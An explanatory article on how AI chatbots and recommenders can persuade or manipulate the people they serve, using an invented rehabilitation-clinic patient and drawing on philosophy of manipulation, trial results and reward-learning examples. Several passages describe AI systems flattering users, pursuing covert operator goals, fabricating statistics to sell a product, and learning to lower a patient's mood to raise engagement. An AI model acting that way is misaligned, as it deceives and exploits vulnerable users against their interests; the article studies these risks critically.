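# Persuasion and manipulation by AI systems of the people they serve

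## How an AI system can influence the person it serves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now hold conversations, choose music and news stories, and remind people to take their pills. Any of these services can change what a person believes, feels and decides to do. People often want this. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point to wide demand for services that persuade people to study, lose weight or learn skills. But a system that can persuade someone to take a daily walk can also persuade them to buy something or drop a complaint, and they may not notice when it shifts from one kind of persuasion to the other.

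Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades over when a doctor, an advertiser or a politician persuades fairly. They care partly because, on a widely held view, a patient whom a doctor has manipulated into agreeing to an operation has not validly consented (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). El-Sayed and colleagues think conversational AI changes the risk of manipulation because it can adjust its approach after every reply and influence someone gradually over a long period, and because no human reviews most of the conversations.

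### Kinds of influence

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Some writers limit the word to reasoned argument, and others extend it to threats. El-Sayed and colleagues use it broadly and count manipulation as one kind of persuasion. So does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, Google DeepMind.

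Suppose a man wants his father to stop driving at night. Asking him to stop is already persuasion. Showing him the optician's report and leaving him to decide is rational persuasion, which means persuading someone with true and relevant reasons that they are free to examine and reject. The father has to be able to follow the reasons, so El-Sayed and colleagues would not count showing him a report full of technical terms he cannot understand as rational persuasion.

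Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The son might say that the headlamps are broken when they work. He could also deceive without saying anything, by leaving an old repair bill on the kitchen table, which is one reason to distinguish deception from lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* treats their definitions as separate problems.

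Coercion is influence by force or threat, which removes acceptable options. A son coerces his father if he wrenches the car keys out of his father's hand. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener calls this physical coercion and contrasts it with coercion by threat, as when a robber demands a victim's money or life. The victim still has a choice, but only one option is acceptable. El-Sayed and colleagues treat coercion as separate from persuasion rather than a form of it, because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion.

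A nudge influences choices by changing how options are arranged, without removing any of them. The son might put a taxi firm's card on the hook where the keys usually hang and move the keys to a drawer. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, also required that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. This condition is easy to overlook, and a change may not meet it if the person cannot get out of bed.

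Now suppose the son remarks that his late mother would have lain awake worrying. This could be a fair reminder or a guilt trip. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, but philosophers dispute this, and some define it mainly by hidden influence, trickery or pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including charm, nagging, exaggeration and guilt, and adds that whether some of them are manipulative may depend on the details. For example, some guilt about night driving may be appropriate if it would put other people in serious danger. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, but still describes it as pervasive and poorly understood.

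These kinds of influence can also occur together. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Judging the coach or the system as a whole is therefore often too coarse, and a reviewer has to look at particular messages.

The manner of influence and its result also need to be judged separately. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, and outcome harm is the damage that results. Someone might use good reasons to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal that contains something their child is allergic to. The child becomes ill even though nobody manipulated the parent. Conversely, tricking a patient into taking a useful medicine can wrong them even if it makes them healthier.

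### Four channels at one bedside

In an invented case, a woman of 74 is recovering from hip surgery in a rehabilitation clinic. A system beside her bed talks with her, plays music, reads out the news and passes on messages from her family. It also listens for falls and changes in her breathing, so the clinic does not allow anyone to switch it off. In her first weeks she cannot walk out of earshot. She is a captive user, meaning a person who cannot in practice leave, mute or replace the system that talks to her.

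An AI system can influence a person most obviously through what it says. When a patient wants to skip her afternoon physiotherapy, the system can explain what the exercise is for and what she risks by missing a day. It can also tell her that the physiotherapist will be terribly disappointed, and either approach may get her to do it.

An AI system can influence the person it serves just as much by what it selects or leaves out. Curated content is music, news, video, messages or replies that a system selects, orders or times for one person. On a given morning, the system might read a widow three news items about burglaries and none about the new tram line, play slow songs from the year her husband died, and hold back until evening a message in which her daughter suggests a second medical opinion. Every item can be true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even nudges that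 only give information may manipulate through the choice of which information to present.

The bedside system has to play some song first, just as a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, but that does not excuse an order that someone designed to steer her. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

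A system can also influence a person through its choice of when to speak. A patient asked about extending her stay may give one answer at 11 a.m., with a nurse in the room, and another at 3 a.m., when she is in pain and alone. El-Sayed and colleagues list the timing of a message, along with age and mental health, among the factors that affect how open a person is to persuasion. A transcript that omits the time of each message would not show this influence at all.

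The last channel is the relationship that the system builds. It uses her grandchildren's names, picks up her turns of phrase, praises her progress and tells her that it enjoys their evenings. El-Sayed and colleagues describe how politeness, mirroring, flattery and claims of common interests build trust and rapport. They also include sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Trust makes people more receptive to both good and bad arguments. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so a display of friendship always carries some risk of deceiving the user. This relationship is the main product of a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. At the bedside, it develops alongside the other three channels, and by the third week the patient may give far more weight to the same sentence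 about physiotherapy than she did on the first day.

An AI system can use what it knows about a person in all four channels. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, and a good adviser would mention rest to someone with a history of burnout. But personalisation also makes bad tactics more effective. If the system knows from its records that this patient is anxious about falling, it can use that knowledge to reassure her or to frighten her.

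### Whose goal the system pursues

Suppose the patient has to decide whether to go home on Friday and asks the system what it thinks. She misses her kitchen. Other parties also have a stake in what the system says, and all of them could describe it as serving her. Her daughter, who works and worries about the stairs, would like her to stay another week. The clinic needs the bed, and it is the operator, the body that deploys the system and sets its goals. The developer, the company that trained the model, benefits when users like their conversations and have more of them. A stairlift manufacturer would pay for the system to mention its product.

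Companies commonly operate AI systems that other companies developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose system. The operator can give the model written instructions, called the system prompt, which may not be shown to the user. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used such instructions to give a model the covert goal of winning the participant over to one side of a question, while it still seemed to be a helpful conversation partner.

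Advertisers can reach people through the same feed as ordinary posts. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported that Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code that recommends both ordinary and advertising posts in the feed of X, the social network.

Even without these other parties, the patient would want conflicting things. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, and second-order desires, the wants we endorse on reflection. At midnight the patient wants another episode, but she also wants to be someone who sleeps, because she has to walk in the morning. Another episode would satisfy the first desire and frustrate the second. To judge whether the system serves her, we have to say which of her interests we mean and who decided to put it first.

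### How developers build these goals in

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set mainly by training the model, not by writing rules. In pretraining, they run text, and often images and audio, through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors in its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

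Post-training adapts the base model to a particular use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to patients' questions. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on what people prefer. For a mathematics problem, developers can reward the correct answer instead. A conversation with a lonely patient has no correct answer to check against, so developers often have to use approval as a measure of benefit, and people can approve of an answer because it is pleasing even when it isn't good. Developers sometimes also use feedback from users to update the system after release, so the patient may be talking to a somewhat different model in her third week.

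A recommender, by contrast, only has to decide what a person sees or hears next, not compose anything. Brown describes the usual four stages on a social media platform. Moderation removes or flags items that break the rules. A quick filter cuts what is left, possibly millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. A ranking model scores each of those, and a final pass adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

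The score is usually a weighted sum. For each item the system estimates the probability of several reactions, multiplies each probability by a number and adds up the results:

Score = (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + (weight of a repost × probability of a repost) + (weight of a like × probability of a like) + …

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that the ranking code that X published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In a made-up example, an argument about hospital funding has a 4% chance of a reply from a certain reader and a 10% chance of a like, so it scores 0.54 + 0.05 = 0.59. A joke has a 1% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a repost and a 40% chance of a like, so it scores 0.135 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.435, and the argument ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0.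 If the other two weights stay as they were, the argument now scores 0.25 and the joke 0.35, so the joke ranks higher.

The reader has not changed in this example. Li and Gao also distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be more or less accurate, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Real formulas also contain terms other than engagement (how much a person uses a system, counted in time, messages or visits). A simplified formula that Brown reproduces adds points for comments and viewing time and subtracts them for probable clickbait. For the bedside system, someone has to decide how much weight to give to the patient listening to a song to the end and how much to her falling asleep.

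### What a controlled trial can show

After two weeks with the system, the patient walks further and feels more hopeful. But her hip is also healing and she has visitors, so she might have improved just as much with a monitor that didn't talk to her. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the system's effect from these other causes.

A randomised trial can test whether an AI system influences its users as a group. Researchers assign people by chance either to use the system or to a control group that does not. With enough people, this spreads age, mood, pain and other factors about evenly between the groups, including factors nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the system is the likely cause.

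The choice of control group determines what a trial measures. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such trials with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with a language model or read fixed information cards that were as one-sided as the model, and then rated their view again. If both groups started at 50, and the conversation group ended at 62 and the card group at 56, the conversation would have had an effect 6 points larger than that of slanted information alone. With a control group that read nothing, the measured effect might have been 12 points.

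A figure of this kind measures efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they interact with the system, compared with a control group. Measuring propensity, which is how often the system uses manipulative tactics, requires a separate count of those tactics in what it said. Even a well-run trial gives an average, and this patient's response may be far from it. Ethics also limits what researchers may try. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because they could not justify causing participants real harm.

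A shift of 6 points also doesn't show whether good reasons or pressure moved people. Whoever is responsible for the bedside system therefore has to start by judging the kind of influence, message by message and across all four channels. They then have to trace the incentives, from the clinic's instructions to the weights in the recommender, to see which way the system is likely to push and where to look. After that, they can measure the influence, because they have a specific suspicion to test. Protection comes last, but the clinic can't wait for perfect measurements before deciding what the system may say to her tonight.

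## Deciding whether an influence is manipulation

If a patient wants to skip her physiotherapy, a bedside AI system can tell her that the physiotherapist will be terribly disappointed. Many people would call that remark manipulative, but for different reasons. Some would object that the physiotherapist's feelings have nothing to do with the patient's hip, others that a missed session is nothing to feel guilty about, and others that the system is putting pressure on her. Philosophers have based definitions of manipulation on each of these objections, and critics have found counterexamples to all of the definitions. The definitions are still useful to a reviewer because each gives the reviewer something to look for in a message.

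### Getting round a person's reasoning

The simplest idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Its best example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a cinema flashes up the name of a drink too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience goes out and buys it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that real subliminal advertising is almost certainly far weaker than its reputation.)

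Taken literally, this definition leaves out most everyday manipulation. For example, the patient who hears about the disappointed physiotherapist still thinks it over before deciding to go. A wider definition, covering any influence that works through something other than reasons, would include cases that are not obviously manipulative. One is a man wearing a suit to a job interview, since a suit is little evidence of how he will work. Another is a graphic photograph on a cigarette packet, even when the smoker learns nothing new from it.

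Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation damages reasoning without bypassing it. In the encyclopedia's account of recent work by Massimo Renzo, manipulators turn a person's ability to respond to reasons against her. The patient cares about the people who look after her, which is usually to her credit, and the system uses that to influence her. But "reasons" can mean moral reasons or selfish ones, and either the reasons she actually has or the ones she thinks she has. The definition is hard to apply until we choose among these meanings.

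Cass Sunstein once defined an action as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Klenk (2021) objects in *(Online) manipulation* that we often have excellent reasons to act without reflecting. For example, shouting "Mind the step!" gives people no time to reflect, but it isn't manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts in his 2025 book that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept. He proposes a legal right against manipulation, for which an approximate definition would be enough, and applies it to AI, deepfakes and "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make an action harder than necessary.

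### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily find it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Rational persuasion and coercion are more open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with or threatening them.

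Their best example is an advertisement that lists a doctor's contact details on a health website, which is harmless in itself. But suppose the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertiser shows the details only to people it suspects are depressed, at the hours when it expects them to feel worst. The details are still true, but the viewer cannot see the targeting. This definition suits AI systems well because they can learn one person's weaknesses from data, adapt to them, and go unnoticed once the person is used to having them around.

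Some manipulation is open. In one example Klenk collects, a father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She can see what he is doing but feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. In another, someone is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. They drink in front of their rival, offer the rival drinks and openly hope for a relapse.

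Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases somebody has tried to hide the influence and failed. They hold that manipulation succeeds only while its target is unaware of it, because a person who knows about an influence can take it into account. But the rival was not hiding anything, and the daughter knew and still gave in. Klenk also points out that, oddly, whether a car salesman had manipulated a customer would depend on whether the customer saw through him. Customers who could have noticed might then share the blame, and the remedy might be to educate customers and leave salesmen alone. By the same logic, a clinic could stop its system from manipulating patients by handing out a leaflet about guilt trips, even if the system kept using them.

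### Tricking someone into a mistake

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello a false belief about his wife and also makes him jealous without cause. On this account, the remark about the physiotherapist is manipulative if she would hardly mind the missed session, or if the remark makes the patient feel far guiltier than missing a session deserves.

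Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers it the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. Suppose a daughter sincerely but wrongly believes that the stairs at home will kill her mother, and frightens her by saying so. By the daughter's standards the fear is fitting, so she has not manipulated her mother. Other philosophers judge the fear by the facts and would count it as faulty. A language model's own standards are hard to identify, so anyone reviewing its messages will mostly have to use the facts.

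Nagging is a hard case for this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times does not trick his parents into believing anything false. In 2025 Noggle answered that people who give in to pressure act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. That may be true of many people, but a parent who buys the phone for some quiet may have judged correctly that it was worth the money.

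In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. She imagines an adviser who wants an insecure president to approve some harsh policies. Flattering him as the kind of man who makes tough decisions is manipulation, but telling him that looking tough will get him re-elected isn't, even though he may then act more selfishly than he should. Barnhill therefore adds that the person must fall short in a way that typically harms their own interests, or is likely to in the situation at hand.

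The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits the person. In another of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. He smiles and takes it. The medicine is good for him, but Barnhill still counts this as manipulation, presumably because people who let flirtation decide such things usually end up worse off.

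Barnhill admits that the account does not cover manipulation of a situation. One parent doesn't want to go camping, so the other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and the reluctant parent agrees so as not to disappoint them, which is a reasonable response to cheering children. A system that passes on family messages could do much the same by telling the grandchildren, before Grandma has decided to leave, that she might be home for Sunday lunch.

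### Pressure

An early account by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, so this is not coercion, but refusing would have been awkward. This account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which explains nagging, emotional blackmail and the disappointed physiotherapist well.

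The pressure account does not explain Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most writers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works this way. In *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012), Blumenthal-Barby also objects that Faden and her co-authors count far too much as manipulation, including a professor's offer of extra credit to students who attend a lecture. Joel Rudinow combined trickery and pressure in 1978 by defining manipulation as deception or playing on someone's supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

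### Indifference to reasons

Klenk shifts the focus from the person being influenced to whoever is influencing them. Someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and choose a method to bring it about without caring whether the method reveals any reasons for it. They would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* calls this attitude indifference, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

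A meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see why a pause would do them good. But if the designers would have sent them even without that effect, because they make people open the app, the reminders are manipulative even when the user happens to benefit.

This account handles both the father and the psychiatrist's advertisement, and it fits AI systems trained to hit a target. But it also counts much ordinary behavior as manipulation. Most shopkeepers do not care whether a display reveals reasons to buy, and parents often use whatever works to get a small child into a coat. Klenk accepts this, does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible.

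Anyone who defines manipulation broadly needs a separate way to decide when it is wrong. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) keep the two judgements apart. To identify manipulation by a chatbot, they look at whether it hides its aim, whether it exploits weaknesses and whether it tailors its approach to the individual. To judge whether the manipulation is wrong, they consider who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, how much more power the other side has, and whether the user can undo their actions.

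### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Suppose developers use an algorithm to test thousands of notifications and keep those that bring people back. It might keep "Your friends are wondering where you are" even though nobody wrote that line to exploit loneliness. If a marketing manager had chosen it for that purpose, we would call it manipulation.

One answer is that the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires intention and the algorithm has none. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, though they accept that people can manipulate others through technology. Other philosophers speak of "manipulation-like" influence, or say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. This answer keeps attention on the people responsible, but it means there may be no manipulator when nobody foresaw what the algorithm would find.

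The opposite answer is that a system can manipulate without intending to, because people sometimes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and it seems right to call the gifts manipulative, although Joan does not consciously mean them that way. Marcia Baron similarly argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what you want and recklessness about how you do it. An algorithm that optimizes for visits without taking account of reasons comes close to this description, if we can say that it has an aim.

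Klenk went further in 2021, suggesting that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, since most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. This argument is no longer convincing for language models, which can explain what an exercise is for and answer objections to it. It still applies to a recommender that scores songs by how likely a patient is to listen to them to the end.

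The encyclopedia also mentions a compromise, which is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This is probably the most practical option for a reviewer, who cannot inspect a system's intentions but can ask for the operator's instructions, the measure developers rewarded and any test results.

### Emotions that fit the facts

A system need not avoid emotion. Barnhill contrasts a guilt trip with what she calls a guilt talk. Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father tells her all weekend that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty and returns it. He repeats himself as much as the father who opposed the holiday and produces the same emotion, but this time she has something to feel guilty about. Noggle likewise distinguishes manipulation from what he calls non-rational counselling, such as vividly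 describing the plight of starving children to someone who has stopped thinking about them.

Suppose the patient is about to cross a wet bathroom floor without her walking frame, and the system warns her sharply that a fall could break her other hip. The warning frightens her, and it should. If the system repeats it every night when she is safely in bed, the warning is still true, but the fear no longer helps her see anything relevant. Judging an emotional appeal therefore means asking whether the emotion and its strength suit the current situation. It is a bad sign if the feeling would vanish once she had the full facts.

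The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter rule for democratic debate, that persuaders should not appeal to emotions they do not share. If AI systems have no emotions, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, this would rule out every emotional appeal they make. That seems too strict, since a warning label on bleach can acceptably appeal to fear even though a label has no emotions. But the rule explains what is wrong with a chatbot telling a user it would be sad if they left, since that appeal depends on the chatbot actually being sad.

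### Steering people for their own good

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because it undermines the person's own deliberation. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the result is bad for them. Even benevolent manipulation therefore involves process harm, which has to be weighed against its benefit. Few philosophers think the process harm always outweighs the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that there is always some moral reason against manipulation, but that more important reasons can outweigh it.

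Benevolent manipulation is easiest to justify when it protects a choice the person has already made. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Blumenthal-Barby describes a patient who hesitates to take psychiatric medication, though without it he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions. His doctor mentions the risks between two descriptions of the benefits. He would probably object if he knew, but the doctor may be protecting more of his autonomy than she infringes.

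Blumenthal-Barby also argues that influence without argument need not threaten autonomy, and proposes six questions for judging such influence in health care. Three concern autonomy: whether the influence blocks or burdens the person's options, whether they know about it and how it works, and what their attitude to it is or would be. The other three concern the relationship: what the person can reasonably expect, what the influencer owes them, and whether the influence would damage the relationship by implying a lack of respect.

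Whether an influence is manipulation depends heavily on who is doing the influencing. A wife who knows that her husband loves tools can buy a new lawnmower to get him to cut the grass, and few would object. Patients expect doctors to be straightforward with them, so it is harder to defend a doctor who wants a patient to take a preventive cancer drug and compares her risk with other women's because relative figures have more effect. Motive matters too. Two doctors might show a patient the same vivid video of what could happen without surgery, one to help him appreciate the consequences and the other because he thinks the patient is too stupid to follow an explanation. If the patient senses that contempt, the video damages his trust.

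Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leads them to their own goals, because it interferes with how they decide. In their example, someone who has struggled with a bad habit all their life finds one day that it has gone. The person would be pleased, but also confused and suspicious, because they could no longer explain their own behaviour. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation may be justified when someone's life is in immediate danger and nothing else would save them, but they expect such cases to be rare. They also see little reason to believe that online manipulators have our interests at heart.

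Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. In a hospital, her view may change why manipulation is wrong more than whether it is wrong, because a patient choosing a treatment already has a right to accurate information.

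Manipulating people for their own good is usually hardest to defend because an honest method was available. Blumenthal-Barby suggests that a surgeon who quotes a survival rate to win consent could simply add how many people die. An AI system has even less excuse than a busy surgeon, because it can ask a patient on Monday what it should do if she wants to skip physiotherapy on Wednesday. If she asks it to push her, she has chosen that push, provided she can still call it off.

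### Before and after a refusal

It can be wrong to press even good arguments on someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to somebody who has every right to decide and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This does not seem to be manipulation, but it is too much influence. An AI system should therefore sometimes withhold a message even if it is true, relevant and open.

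While the patient is deciding whether to get out of bed, she needs reasons, including uncomfortable ones. A system that kept quiet about the risks of staying in bed, for fear of influencing her, would let her down. Once she has made a competent refusal, meaning that she can understand the choice and weigh it up, a system that repeats the arguments every hour is probably relying on her getting tired. Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose resistance has worn down can form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. Repeating a true statement can therefore turn rational persuasion into pressure.

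The system can reasonably raise the subject again if the patient asks a question or a scan shows something she did not know when she refused. It can then say what is new and accept her answer. If staff doubt that she is competent, a clinician should assess her. Disagreeing with them does not by itself show that she is incompetent.

Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, recommend similar restraint for language models that explain treatments to children and parents. If the child, parents and doctors disagree, the system should record the disagreement and flag cases that may need a court, but not try to settle the dispute itself. In England and Wales, parents or courts can override even a mature child's refusal if treatment is in the child's best interests. In adult medicine, patients are presumed to decide for themselves, so a system has even less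 justification for arguing with a competent adult who has refused.

### Six questions to ask

Reviewers can start without choosing a definition of manipulation. Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. Reviewers can draw six questions from the accounts above.

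1. Is it true? This includes the overall impression, which can be false even if every sentence is accurate.
2. Is it open? The person should be able to tell that the system is trying to influence them, how, and on whose behalf.
3. Does it engage reasons? The message should help them see something that bears on the choice, and an emotion that fits the facts can do this.
4. Whose goal is it? A goal that the person has chosen is different from one that the operator or a relative has chosen for them.
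5. Can the person decline? They should be able to refuse both the suggestion and any more talk about it, without the system turning cold or trying again an hour later.
6. Would they endorse it on learning of it? The description they judge should include the method and who gains from it.

A "no" does not prove manipulation. A surprise party fails the second question, and hardly anyone minds. Reviewers should treat each "no" as something the operator has to justify rather than add up the answers, because passing the other five questions does not make a lie acceptable.

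The last question is the hardest to answer without asking the patient. Blumenthal-Barby notes that her answer may depend on how we describe the influence. "Your doctor framed it this way to get you to agree" sounds worse than "she knew that you tend to overestimate risks". Because people differ, a health campaign can at best go by what most of them would accept. A bedside system serves one patient, so somebody can ask her, and should preferably do so before the system has spent weeks winning her trust.

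### A clear case and a disputed one

Suppose a stairlift company pays for recommendations. The system knows from the patient's records that she is afraid of falling. At 3 a.m. it tells her that most people who have her operation fall on the stairs within a month, and that one company can install a lift by Friday. It has made up the claim about falls, and it doesn't mention the payment. She could say no to the stairlift, but the message fails every other question. It also counts as manipulation on the main accounts, since the system has deceived her, hidden its purpose, exploited her fear and shown no interest in whether she has a good reason to buy. If she wasn't taken in, there is no outcome harm, but the attempt was still wrong.

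Now suppose the system has found that patients agree to physiotherapy more often after hearing cheerful music, so it plays cheerful music half an hour before each session without saying why. The patient wants to walk again, she can still refuse the session, and the system has told her nothing false. But it hasn't disclosed the influence, and the music gives her no reason to exercise.

The accounts disagree about this case. Susser and colleagues' account makes the music plausibly manipulative, like a cafeteria's placing healthy food at eye level to steer people without their noticing. Klenk would count it as manipulation because whoever chose the music cared only about whether it worked. On the pressure account, it is not manipulation. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the cheerfulness distorts her judgement or lifts a gloom that was already distorting it.

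Barnhill's examples could support either verdict. Sellers who bake cookies to make their house smell inviting manipulate buyers, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window does not, perhaps because the smell is relevant to buying cookies and irrelevant to buying a house. The patient learns nothing about her hip from cheerful music, so her case resembles the house sale. But if her low mood is the only thing keeping her in bed, improving it may be relevant.

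The clinic can settle much of this by telling her what the music is for and asking whether she wants it. If she agrees, the influence is no longer hidden. Klenk could still call it manipulation, since the music itself reveals no reasons, but would have little reason to object. If she would rather have silence before physiotherapy, the system should leave the music off.

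## Tracing what the system is rewarded for and how selected content changes mood

A bedside system might play cheerful music before physiotherapy because a clinician asked for it, or because an algorithm tried many kinds of music and kept the one that preceded the best attendance. In the second case, nobody decided to influence the patient's mood, and the system can do so without any concept of mood. The same process can make the patient feel worse if that leads to more reward.

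### How changing a person can pay

Researchers usually describe this process in the notation of reinforcement learning. The state, s, is the situation at a given moment, including how the patient feels. The action, a, is what the system does, such as playing a song. The reward, r, is the number that the developer or operator has chosen to count as success. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

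r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r₍H−1₎

H is the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total. An action earns some reward at once and also changes the next state, which affects how much reward the system can earn later. The patient's mood is part of that state. An increase in reward counts the same towards the total whether it came from serving her better or from changing her.

Suppose the clinic rewards the system for how often patients use it. One patient uses it 4 times a day when her mood is neutral and 7 times when it is low, because she is lonelier and sleeps badly. Under Policy A, the system plays what she asks for and delivers family messages promptly, and her mood is neutral on 90% of days. Under Policy B, it plays sad songs in the evening and delivers the messages late, and her mood is neutral on 50% of days.

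Policy A: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3 uses a day

Policy B: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 uses a day

A system rewarded for use will settle on B, although the patient now feels low on five days in ten instead of one. It doesn't need to measure her mood, only to detect that late messages tend to precede more use. B will also be selected if a developer tries two versions on different wards and keeps the one that patients use more, even if the system learns nothing from her.

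The clinic could subtract a penalty, c, for every low day. Policy A would then score 4.3 − 0.1c and policy B 5.5 − 0.5c, so A scores higher only if c is greater than 3, the number of extra uses that a low day brings. With a penalty of 1, B would still lead by 5.0 to 4.2. The clinic would also have to measure mood, and a system rewarded for good answers to a mood questionnaire might learn to influence the answers, for example by asking the questions just after her favourite song.

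These invented figures show an incentive, but a real system may not act on it. It can do so only if it is able to affect her mood, training includes something like policy B, and the gain stands out from ordinary variation. A reviewer can check some of this by asking the operator what it rewards, over what period, and which versions it compared before choosing this one. An unhappy user can also leave most platforms, which lowers the reward, but a captive user cannot.

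### Recommenders that make people easier to please

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this incentive on simulated users. It represented each user's preferences and each item of content as directions in a space, with high engagement when the two pointed the same way. The users' preferences gradually drifted towards ones that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. Users whose preferences lay in one region of the space also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences into that region.

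The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over a longer period. The long-horizon recommender pushed users far from their initial preferences and gathered them in the profitable region. It earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. When the researchers scored the same content by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon recommender's content was worthless, at −0.08, while the short-sighted one's scored 1.99.

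The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. Changing the reward worked better. Carroll and colleagues rewarded the recommender for content that users would also have liked under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, which would matter to a company that depends on it.

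They also showed how an operator might look for such shifts before releasing a recommender. A model trained on past records of what users saw and chose could predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender, nearly as well as a method that knew the true rules. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find an incentive to manipulate where one exists, though it doesn't measure how often real platforms contain one.

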